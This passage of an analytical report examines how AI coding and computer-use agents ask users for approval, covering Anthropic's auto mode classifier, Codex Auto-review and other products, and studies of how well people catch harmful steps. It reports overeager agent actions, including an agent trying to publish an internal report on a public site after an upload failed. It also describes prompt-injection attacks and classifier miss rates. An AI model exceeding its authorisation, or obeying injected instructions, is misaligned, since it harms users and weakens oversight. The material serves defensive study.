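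Developers may combine several risky actions into one question if the actions are imminent and well defined, but shouldn't include later steps that are still unclear. Leaving those steps out limits how much a user can approve with one mistaken "yes".

### Anthropic's computer-use agents

Anthropic has changed what a flag does in its computer-use interface for developers. According to an earlier version of the documentation, when a classifier found a possible prompt injection in a screenshot, the model was steered to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. Under the current wording, the model instead checks whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. The version for the August 2026 toolset has the same rule.

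Under the old rule, a false alarm about a cookie banner would have led the model to ask the user. Under the new one, the model might decide that the banner contains no instructions, dismiss it and carry on. This could avoid many needless questions, but it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, although the classifier's warning should make the model more suspicious. These Anthropic documents contain no figures comparing the two approaches.

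Developers who don't want this protection have to contact Anthropic's support team, which is harder than adding a line of code that acknowledges every warning. But the model's questions still reach the application as ordinary text, and the developer has to make sure that a person sees them.

Anthropic says that in its own desktop product, Claude asks permission before using each application, and that the product blocks some sensitive applications, such as trading platforms, by default. In the coding version, Anthropic limits each approval to the current session and adds a warning if the application gives access to the command line, files or system settings. The agent's screenshots also leave out the terminal window where the user's session runs.

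This produces far fewer questions than asking about each click, but each answer covers much more. A user who approves a browser so the agent can buy a train ticket also gives it access to whatever else is open there. Anthropic's injection scanning still applies after the approval.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode makes asking the user a last resort. Without a check, the agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project, where version control makes changes easy to review. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

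The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The table shows Anthropic's own results, where "overeager" actions are real cases in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorised.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
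|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11 per cent of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. This is a better trade-off than the hypothetical second check considered earlier, which cleared 80 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real ones.

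The effect on long tasks is large. If errors were independent and every block ended the run, only about 1 per cent of harmless runs with 50 such actions would finish with the first stage alone, compared with 82 per cent with both stages. With 200 actions, even the two-stage classifier would stop more than half of the harmless runs. Anthropic gives this as a reason for deny-and-continue, since a false alarm then usually leads to one retry. Anthropic's only estimate of *g* is "usually", so it is unclear how many false alarms the agent fails to get around.

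The 17 per cent miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic's first-stage figure of 6.6 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so the company may have averaged several runs.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Asking would help because only the user knows what they meant. *SAFETY SENTRY*'s filter has "ask" as a third option for such cases, but auto mode's classifier can only allow or block.

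Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since it published those figures. It reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. In a separate experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic gave no new false positive rate with these results, so the 0.4 per cent figure may be out of date.

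After a block, the agent can look for a safer route or ask the user for permission. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Because the classifier reads the user's messages, a clear reply can authorise an action the classifier would otherwise block.

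When the agent reaches the limit on blocks described earlier, it goes back to asking the user for manual approval. According to two unofficial guides, Arantic Docs and Claude Almanac, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Arantic Docs adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. Claude Almanac mentions a list of recent denials from which the user can retry an action with manual approval. This could let the user recover a wrongly blocked action without being interrupted, provided they look at the list.

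In auto mode, some actions stay blocked even if the user approves them. Anthropic designed the classifier never to allow data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside server. A user who wants to do this must switch to another mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. These blocks protect against a careless "yes", but not against an attacker who persuades the user to run the command.

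Users can also write fixed rules that deny an action or require Claude Code to ask first. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier checks the action. Anthropic adds that deny rules hold even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October it announced that it would soon do the same for most Claude apps on those plans. For these users, an automatic check will replace most routine permission prompts, and more of the remaining questions will come after a blocked action.

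### Codex Auto-review, Chrome and Copilot Studio

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a permission mode called Auto-review, which Anthropic treats as the counterpart of its own auto mode. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two in July 2026. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on every model. About 42 of the 720 attacks (5.83 per cent) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, and none succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode.

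The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. With permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models fell for only 0.09 per cent of attacks on average, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03 per cent of attacks with full access, and Auto-review prevented about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

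Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test. The published results cover only attacks, so they don't show how many harmless actions either mode blocked or how often it interrupted the user.

Codex can also operate a Mac while its owner is away, temporarily unlocking it for an active task and keeping every display covered. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again. Nobody can supervise the task by watching the screen, so a design like Operator's watch mode wouldn't work.

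Google's Chrome more often asks based on the type of site or action. According to Parker, its agent asks before it visits sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and before it uses a password saved in Google's password manager. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages, and either asks for permission or has the user complete the step. Like auto mode, Chrome's separate action checker tries deny-and-continue first. It vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal and sends the planning model the reason, so the agent can revise its plan. If this keeps failing, control can return to the user.

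Google's developer interface resembles OpenAI's. Google runs an internal safety system on the model's proposed action and may return a `safety_decision` with that action. The application then has to ask the user for any required confirmation.

Someone other than the user may also answer. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building workplace agents, a company can appoint reviewers. When the model detects potentially malicious instructions, Microsoft notifies the reviewers, who decide whether the run continues. A trained reviewer might recognise an attack that most users would miss, but might know less than the user about the task's purpose.

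Copilot Studio's agents can also ask reviewers for missing information. Microsoft warns that these requests may not appear when a person would want one, or may appear unnecessarily, and that companies shouldn't rely on them as a safety mechanism.

### What each approval covers

An attacker may be able to make the agent's question misleading, so what the user sees and how much one approval allows matter as much as whether the agent asks. The table compares the main designs.

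| Product | What triggers the question | What the user is shown | What approval covers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's injection monitor (2025) | Suspected injection on the screen | A warning, with a choice to proceed or stay paused | Continuing the paused task | The task stays paused |
| OpenAI's API | Suspicious screen content, or an irrelevant or sensitive site | Whatever the developer displays; the API supplies a code and a message | The flagged call, which may contain several actions | The run cannot continue unless the program acknowledges the check itself |
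| Anthropic's API | The model decides to ask after a classifier's warning | A question in the model's own words | Whatever the user's reply authorises | The developer must handle it, or opt out of the protection |
| Claude on the desktop | First use of an application | A request for access; the coding version warns about powerful applications | The application, for the current session in the coding version | The agent gets no access |
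| Claude Code's auto mode | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | A manual permission prompt | The action in the prompt, after which auto mode resumes, according to the unofficial guides | The process ends if there is no interface for asking |
| Chrome | A sensitive site, a saved password, or a purchase, payment or message | A request to approve the step or complete it | That site visit, sign-in or action | The agent waits at that step |
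| Copilot Studio | Potentially malicious instructions | A notification to an appointed reviewer | Continuing the run | The run waits for a reviewer |

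## Experiments with people: do they catch the harmful step?

A researcher who simulates a user can choose any value for *h*, the share of harmful flagged steps that the user refuses. In experiments with real people, the share caught has ranged from under 10 per cent to about two thirds. Hardly any of these experiments tested a safety filter's alarm directly, so how well their results apply depends on how closely each one resembles that situation.

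### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest controlled test in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

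The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reported how many commands only one side stopped, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

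If the agent had asked the testers only about the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, and they had answered as they did in the test, they would have stopped 137 dangerous commands and let the other 800 run. Protection would have dropped from 89 per cent under a hard stop to 13 per cent.

Having people review the commands that the classifier allows, rather than those it blocks, would have helped very little. It would have stopped six more commands, raising protection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught only six, so people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

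The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of ordinary prompts, so late in the session the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

Habituation would explain the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through faster than the others from the start.

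### Nothing at stake and no warning

With 1,053 testers, chance alone can't explain the low refusal rate. The true rate for people like these, in this environment, is probably between 12 and 16 per cent. What the same people would do at their own computers is less certain.

The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and someone who realised that a command could damage only a disposable test environment might reasonably have approved it. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Having nothing at stake seems likely to matter more, so people may do somewhat better on their own projects, but the experiment does not show how much better.

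Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and the result supported a decision it announced in the same article. It didn't publish the list of dangerous commands or the share of harmless prompts that the testers and the classifier refused. Without that share, readers can't weigh the 89 per cent against the harmless commands that the classifier would also have blocked.

The most important limitation for filter-triggered confirmation is that the prompts contained no warning. The dangerous command appeared in the same kind of dialog as the earlier harmless ones, so the testers had to spot the danger on their own.

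Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, responded the day after Anthropic's article appeared. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

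Willison's example was a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool steals the user's data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A person asked to approve the download probably wouldn't stop it either, because the command looks like ordinary preparation for a test.

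### People who know there are threats

People catch far more of the dangerous commands when they know to expect some. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, players caught an average of 66.3 per cent of the threats.

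Players missed 11.7 per cent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, but 35 per cent of commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as those storing passwords for cloud services. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, approving it 64.7 per cent of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has saved as "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and players could see the script in the agent's history log, just above the prompt. Most apparently didn't read it or didn't understand it.

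The players' vigilance also led them to block harmless commands. They blocked a command that clears out old build files 45 per cent of the time, and one that switches to a company's internal package server 59 per cent of the time. These were among the most confusing harmless commands, so their rates don't represent the average, but for commands like them *a* would be only about 0.4 to 0.55. Only 20.8 per cent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

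About 34 per cent of the commands in the game were threats, a far higher share than a real user would see. The players also chose to play a game about spotting threats, and they lost only points for a mistake. The results are more useful for comparing types of command than for estimating how many real attacks people would catch.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting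 something and reading private information.

Yan's counts imply that people with their own rules blocked roughly 40 per cent of overreach, compared with roughly 60 per cent for people who judged every action and 54 per cent for the automated reviewer. The group with its own rules was 20.1 percentage points below the group that judged every action and 14.5 points below the automated reviewer. So people who judged every action did about as well as the automated reviewer, unlike in Anthropic's experiment.

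People in Yan's study had an easier question because they only had to compare an action with a request they knew. They had also practised on two examples of each kind of consequence before the simulated day began. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, so participants had frequent reminders that the agent could go wrong.

The result for the rules fits poorly with the habituation curve in the decision model, which assumes that people are more careful when asked fewer questions. People with rules answered an average of 10.9 questions, compared with 18 for those who judged every action, and a larger share of their questions concerned overreach, yet they approved more of it. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone clicked to approve 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

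People who had already set rules may have felt protected and looked less closely. But the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It does suggest that asking people fewer questions won't automatically improve their answers.

### People watching an agent work

Some agents let the user watch the screen and step in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 websites. Each website contained one *dark pattern*, a design that pushes visitors into a choice they might not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and a confusingly worded opt-out. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They could let the recording play on, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

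The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks when they oversaw Operator. But four of those 14 are ties in its results table, so people avoided the dark pattern more often in ten tasks and less often in two. About a dozen people or fewer did each task in each condition, and many of the differences amount to one or two people.

The results are more informative when the tasks are separated by what Operator did in an earlier test without human overseers. On 11 of the sites, Operator had avoided the dark pattern on its own, and people overseeing it avoided the pattern about 98 per cent of the time, mostly by letting it carry on. On the other five, Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation, and overseers avoided the dark pattern only about 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent when they did the tasks themselves.

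Overseers often protected themselves without noticing the dark pattern. They skipped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. A user asked to judge a cookie banner at step 12 may also have seen little of the page around it.

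People can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people locate a computer-use agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly improved their accuracy.

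Surveys are therefore weak evidence of how well people check. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

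People seem to like having specific moments at which to check. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 39 of the 48 participants preferred scheduled checks to a single check at the end. In the preliminary study, six of eight people said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look. A filter's alarm could provide such a moment, though people would still have to recognise what is wrong.

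### When an alarm interrupts the task

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, came closest to testing this. They gave each of 303 people three of nine realistic tasks, with agents the researchers had already compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV altered the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, an AI travel agent inflated a competitor's price to steer the user towards a preferred company.

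The researchers compared three kinds of warning. Some participants saw a general notice once at the start, some saw a small reminder beside every answer, and some got a dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until they acknowledged it. After the tasks, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual. With the notice, 8.6 per cent answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20 per cent with the reminder and 25 per cent with the dialog. Fewer correctly described the attack, 2.7 per cent with the notice and 17.2 per cent with the dialog.

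An alarm that interrupts the task roughly tripled the share of people who noticed a problem, but even then three in four reported nothing unusual. Li and colleagues measured what people remembered noticing, not whether they stopped the agent, so these figures aren't values of *h*. The exact percentages also call for some caution, because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes (101, 103 and 99 in the text, but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables).

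The dialog helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed something rose from 9.8 per cent with the notice to 50 per cent with the dialog in a web search task, and from 6.3 to 40 per cent in a cover letter task. It rose less in the travel booking task, from 7.9 to 15 per cent, and in the email task, from 9.3 to 15 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning has to interrupt people and give them an easy way to verify the danger. A good imitation of a cookie banner is probably closer to the travel booking task, since nothing on the screen shows that it is fake.

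Warnings could also reassure people. Participants who saw reminders or dialogs but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who take an alarm as proof that the system is protecting them may be more willing to click "continue".

Li and colleagues also argue that technical experts are more vulnerable than other people, partly because 6.8 per cent of experts spotted an attack after the notice, compared with 9.6 per cent of general users. But there were only 69 experts, so the gap would have closed if two more of them had noticed something.

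The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Participants | What they oversaw | Harmful steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | Routine coding prompts, one of them dangerous | 13.6% refused |
| scalex.dev | Over 40,000 plays | A timed game, about a third of commands dangerous | 66.3% refused |
| Yan | 113 people, in three groups | 18 everyday actions, seven of them unrequested | About 60% when judging every action, 40% with their own rules |
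| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | 22 people | Recordings of Operator on manipulative websites | About 54% avoided on the five sites where Operator had asked |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people | Three tasks each with a compromised agent | 8.6% noticed after a notice, 25% after an interrupting dialog |

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who didn't expect an attack mostly missed it, even though every task contained one. The players in the game caught far more because they knew what to look for. An alarm might give an ordinary user some of the same advantage.

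### Browser warnings that name a danger

Web browsers have long interrupted people with this kind of alarm. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings shown to real users. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
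| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded between 77 and 93 per cent of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they were using their own computers, rarely saw such warnings, and got a full-page message describing the danger. These results are the best reason to expect people to refuse more harmful steps after a filter's alarm than the testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

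But people can heed a warning without judging it correctly. If they refused 93 per cent of flagged steps whether or not the steps were harmful, *h* would be 0.93 but *a* only 0.07, and asking would save almost no work. The browser data show how often people continued, but not whether they were right to. People also usually lose little by leaving a suspicious site, whereas an agent's user loses work by stopping and so has more reason to click "continue".

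Certificate warnings are probably closer to a noisy safety filter. They appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, which can happen when a harmless site is badly configured. Chrome users clicked through most of them. Akhawe and Felt suggest that Firefox's lower click-through rate may partly be because it remembers exceptions, so people don't get repeat warnings about the same site. An agent could also remember that the user had approved a seller's banner, although an attacker who later took over that banner would benefit from the exception.

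People can habituate to warnings quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time they saw the same warning, and kept falling after that. It dropped less when the warning looked different each time. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a paper on warnings for chatbot users, also recommends limiting redundant warnings, but notes that longer field tests are needed to tell whether attention lasts once the novelty wears off.

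Changing a warning's colour or layout can make people look at it again, but it doesn't reduce false alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), people responded to alarms while working on another task. Most roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so they ignored many alarms from an unreliable system.

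In the decision model's example, only 4.3 per cent of flagged steps were harmful. A user who refused 4.3 per cent of flagged steps without looking at them would stop about one attack in 23, a lower rate than Anthropic's testers achieved with no warning. Users can do better by examining each alarm, but only if the dialog contains information that helps them judge whether the step is harmful.

Many approval prompts don't explain what an action would do or why it is risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that prompts which ask only "Allow this action?" leave users essentially guessing, and contrasts them with prompts that explain the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. Some showed a command but not what it would do to the user's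 files. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

The pace of alarms also matters. The testers who refused 5 per cent of dangerous commands had answered at least 50 prompts in one session. With the middle filter in the decision model, a user gets about ten alarms a week and would typically see about 22 false ones for each real one, so the first real alarm would arrive after about two weeks on average. Ten alarms a week may be few enough to keep people from clicking automatically, but by the time a real one arrived they would also have two weeks of evidence that the alarms are wrong. An experiment that showed people false alarms for weeks before a real one would help settle which effect is stronger.

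### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also ask users less often by predicting their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for decisions about sharing personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share, such as whether a booking tool could have their passport details. They could choose "always", "never", or a one-time yes or no.

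The researchers then built a predictor from two models. One was a language model, which received the person's age range, education, attitudes to privacy and earlier decisions. The other, of the kind used to recommend films, matched the person with others who had made similar choices and passed its most confident predictions to the language model.

The combined system predicted 66.9 per cent of answers correctly without any of the person's earlier decisions, 77.7 per cent with their decisions on one to four earlier requests to the assistant, and 85.1 per cent with their full history. The table converts the published error rates into mistakes per 100 decisions.

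| Earlier requests | Accuracy | Data shared against the user's wishes | Data wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 9.4 | 23.8 |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| 4–16 (full history) | 85.1% | 4.7 | 10.3 |

Most of the early improvement came from the system withholding less of the data that the user was happy to share. A short history did much less to prevent unwanted sharing. After one to four earlier requests, the system still granted 25.4 per cent of the requests that the user would have refused, down from 30.6 per cent with no history.

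Users allowed sharing in about 69 per cent of the decisions in the test, so a program that always allowed it would have been slightly more accurate than the system with no history, although it would have shared everything that users wanted to keep private. The test also included only "always" and "never" answers. It left out one-time decisions, which made up more than half of all the answers in the study and are probably harder to predict.

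Wu and colleagues suggest automating only the confident predictions and asking the user about the rest. At a strict setting, the system answered only 25.9 per cent of requests and was right on 94.4 per cent of those. The user would still be asked about roughly three quarters of requests, and about one automatic answer in 18 would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for music preferences but not for bank details, especially since the system was right only 59.1 per cent of the time about payment methods.

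A user's past choices are good evidence of whether they like sharing their travel plans, so predicting preferences is a reasonable way to reduce routine permission prompts. Prediction is much less suitable for answering alarms, because past choices are poor evidence of whether a banner is genuine.

People's past answers can also be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2 per cent of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would learn to share it too. If a user had approved every alarm without reading it, the predictor would learn to approve the next attack without asking them.

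## What usage data show about approvals and interruptions

The people in those experiments knew they were taking part in a study or playing a game. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some data on what people do when a coding agent works on their own projects. Nearly all of it concerns routine permission prompts, not a filter's alarms.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes the figure to telemetry, the usage records that the software sends to the company. By August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97 per cent, so the share of prompts refused had fallen from 7 to 3 per cent.

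Growing approval fatigue, which Anthropic says appeared within weeks, could explain this. But so could a better agent, which would propose fewer commands worth refusing, or an influx of new users, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. Anthropic did not publish the period or the number of prompts behind either figure, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

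A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless, because when harmful prompts are rare, the rate barely depends on *h*, the share of harmful steps that the user refuses. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.9 per cent, while someone who reads nothing will approve 100 per cent. If users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts at that base rate, at least 29 of those refusals will be of harmless commands that they didn't want for some other reason.

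A high approval rate can go with good protection, as tests of OpenAI's automatic reviewer show. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer on requests by Codex to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without asking. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. It also denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The 99.1 per cent is probably a little high for comparison with Claude Code, because the researchers measured it against requests that users had approved.

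The better evidence of inattention is Anthropic's experiment, in which 1,053 testers refused only 13.6 per cent of commands known to be dangerous.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also show the user a plan for approval. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

Part of the difference would exist even if people paid equal attention to both, because a plan can be wrong in many more ways than a single command, and someone who rejects a plan may only want a revision. People also seem to care more about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about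 what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts usually concern how to do the work, which users mostly leave to the agent.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 65 per cent said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, and 51 per cent when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. But in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6 per cent of participants said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6 per cent said they did so for unexpected requests.

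A plan's timing probably helps too. The plan usually arrives before most of the work, when the user may still be at the computer and rejecting it wastes little work. A filter's alarm about a cookie banner at step 12 lacks these advantages. The alarm might get more attention if it described the consequence for the user, such as "This button leads to a different ticket seller", instead of reporting suspicious instructions. The contrast between plans and commands makes this plausible but isn't a test of it.

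### How people avoid questions

Many users turn off some approval questions in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an *allow-rule*, which lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second permission is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete or upload files. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

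Sixty-two per cent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, and that a "sizable minority" allow every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

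In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a reporter tried the agent in Microsoft's code editor with default approvals. It stopped for permission nine times in one test and 13 times in another, mostly to fetch data from GitHub and check word counts. This is one person's experience, but it resembles the pattern in the developers' own figures. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a single setting that approves all tools in every project, so a frustrated user can remove the prompts in one step.

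Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that general warnings about risks will make people read each prompt.

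### When users remove the protection

If a quarter of sessions run without prompts and dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, prompts can stop at most 75 per cent of those commands, even if users refuse every one they are shown. If users refuse 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they are shown, prompts would stop about 10 per cent of all dangerous commands. This may overstate the problem, since some people switch prompts off only inside an isolated container, where the agent can do less damage. Anthropic supplies a container for this purpose but doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts used one.

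The decision model assumed that everyone keeps the safety filter on. If only a share *s* of sessions have it on, the share of attacks that get through is 1 − *sr* under a hard stop and 1 − *srh* if the agent asks. With the middle filter (*r* = 0.9, *h* = 0.6) always on, a hard stop lets 10 per cent of attacks through and asking lets 46 per cent through. But if hard stops annoy users so much that they disable the filter in half of their sessions, 55 per cent of attacks get through, which is worse than asking if users leave the asking version on. The two would let the same share through if users disabled the hard-stop version in 40 per cent of sessions.

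These shares are invented, and a product may not let users disable its filter. But the example shows why the safest response to a single flag may not give the best protection overall. Asking can also lead users to disable the filter if false alarms are frequent enough.

Developers have tried to reduce the number of questions so that users have less reason to avoid them. Anthropic reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. Auto mode suspends very broad allow-rules while it runs, because otherwise the classifier would never check the commands that could do the most damage.

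Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer and were approved | 713 |
| Were denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Were denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have produced 720 questions, while Auto-review produced three, all after a flag. This is close to the combination that did well in the decision model, in which the agent looks for another route first and asks only if it can't find one. OpenAI says Codex recovers from more than half of denials, so *g*, the chance of finding another route, is above 0.5 here, compared with about 0.1 for the household robot under RoboSafe.

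The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were false alarms, or what the users answered. The same information is missing for Gusto, a payroll software company. According to Anthropic, about 10 per cent of Gusto's auto mode sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. A filter that raised only false alarms could produce the same percentage, though Anthropic calls the figure evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

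### How approval and interruption change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

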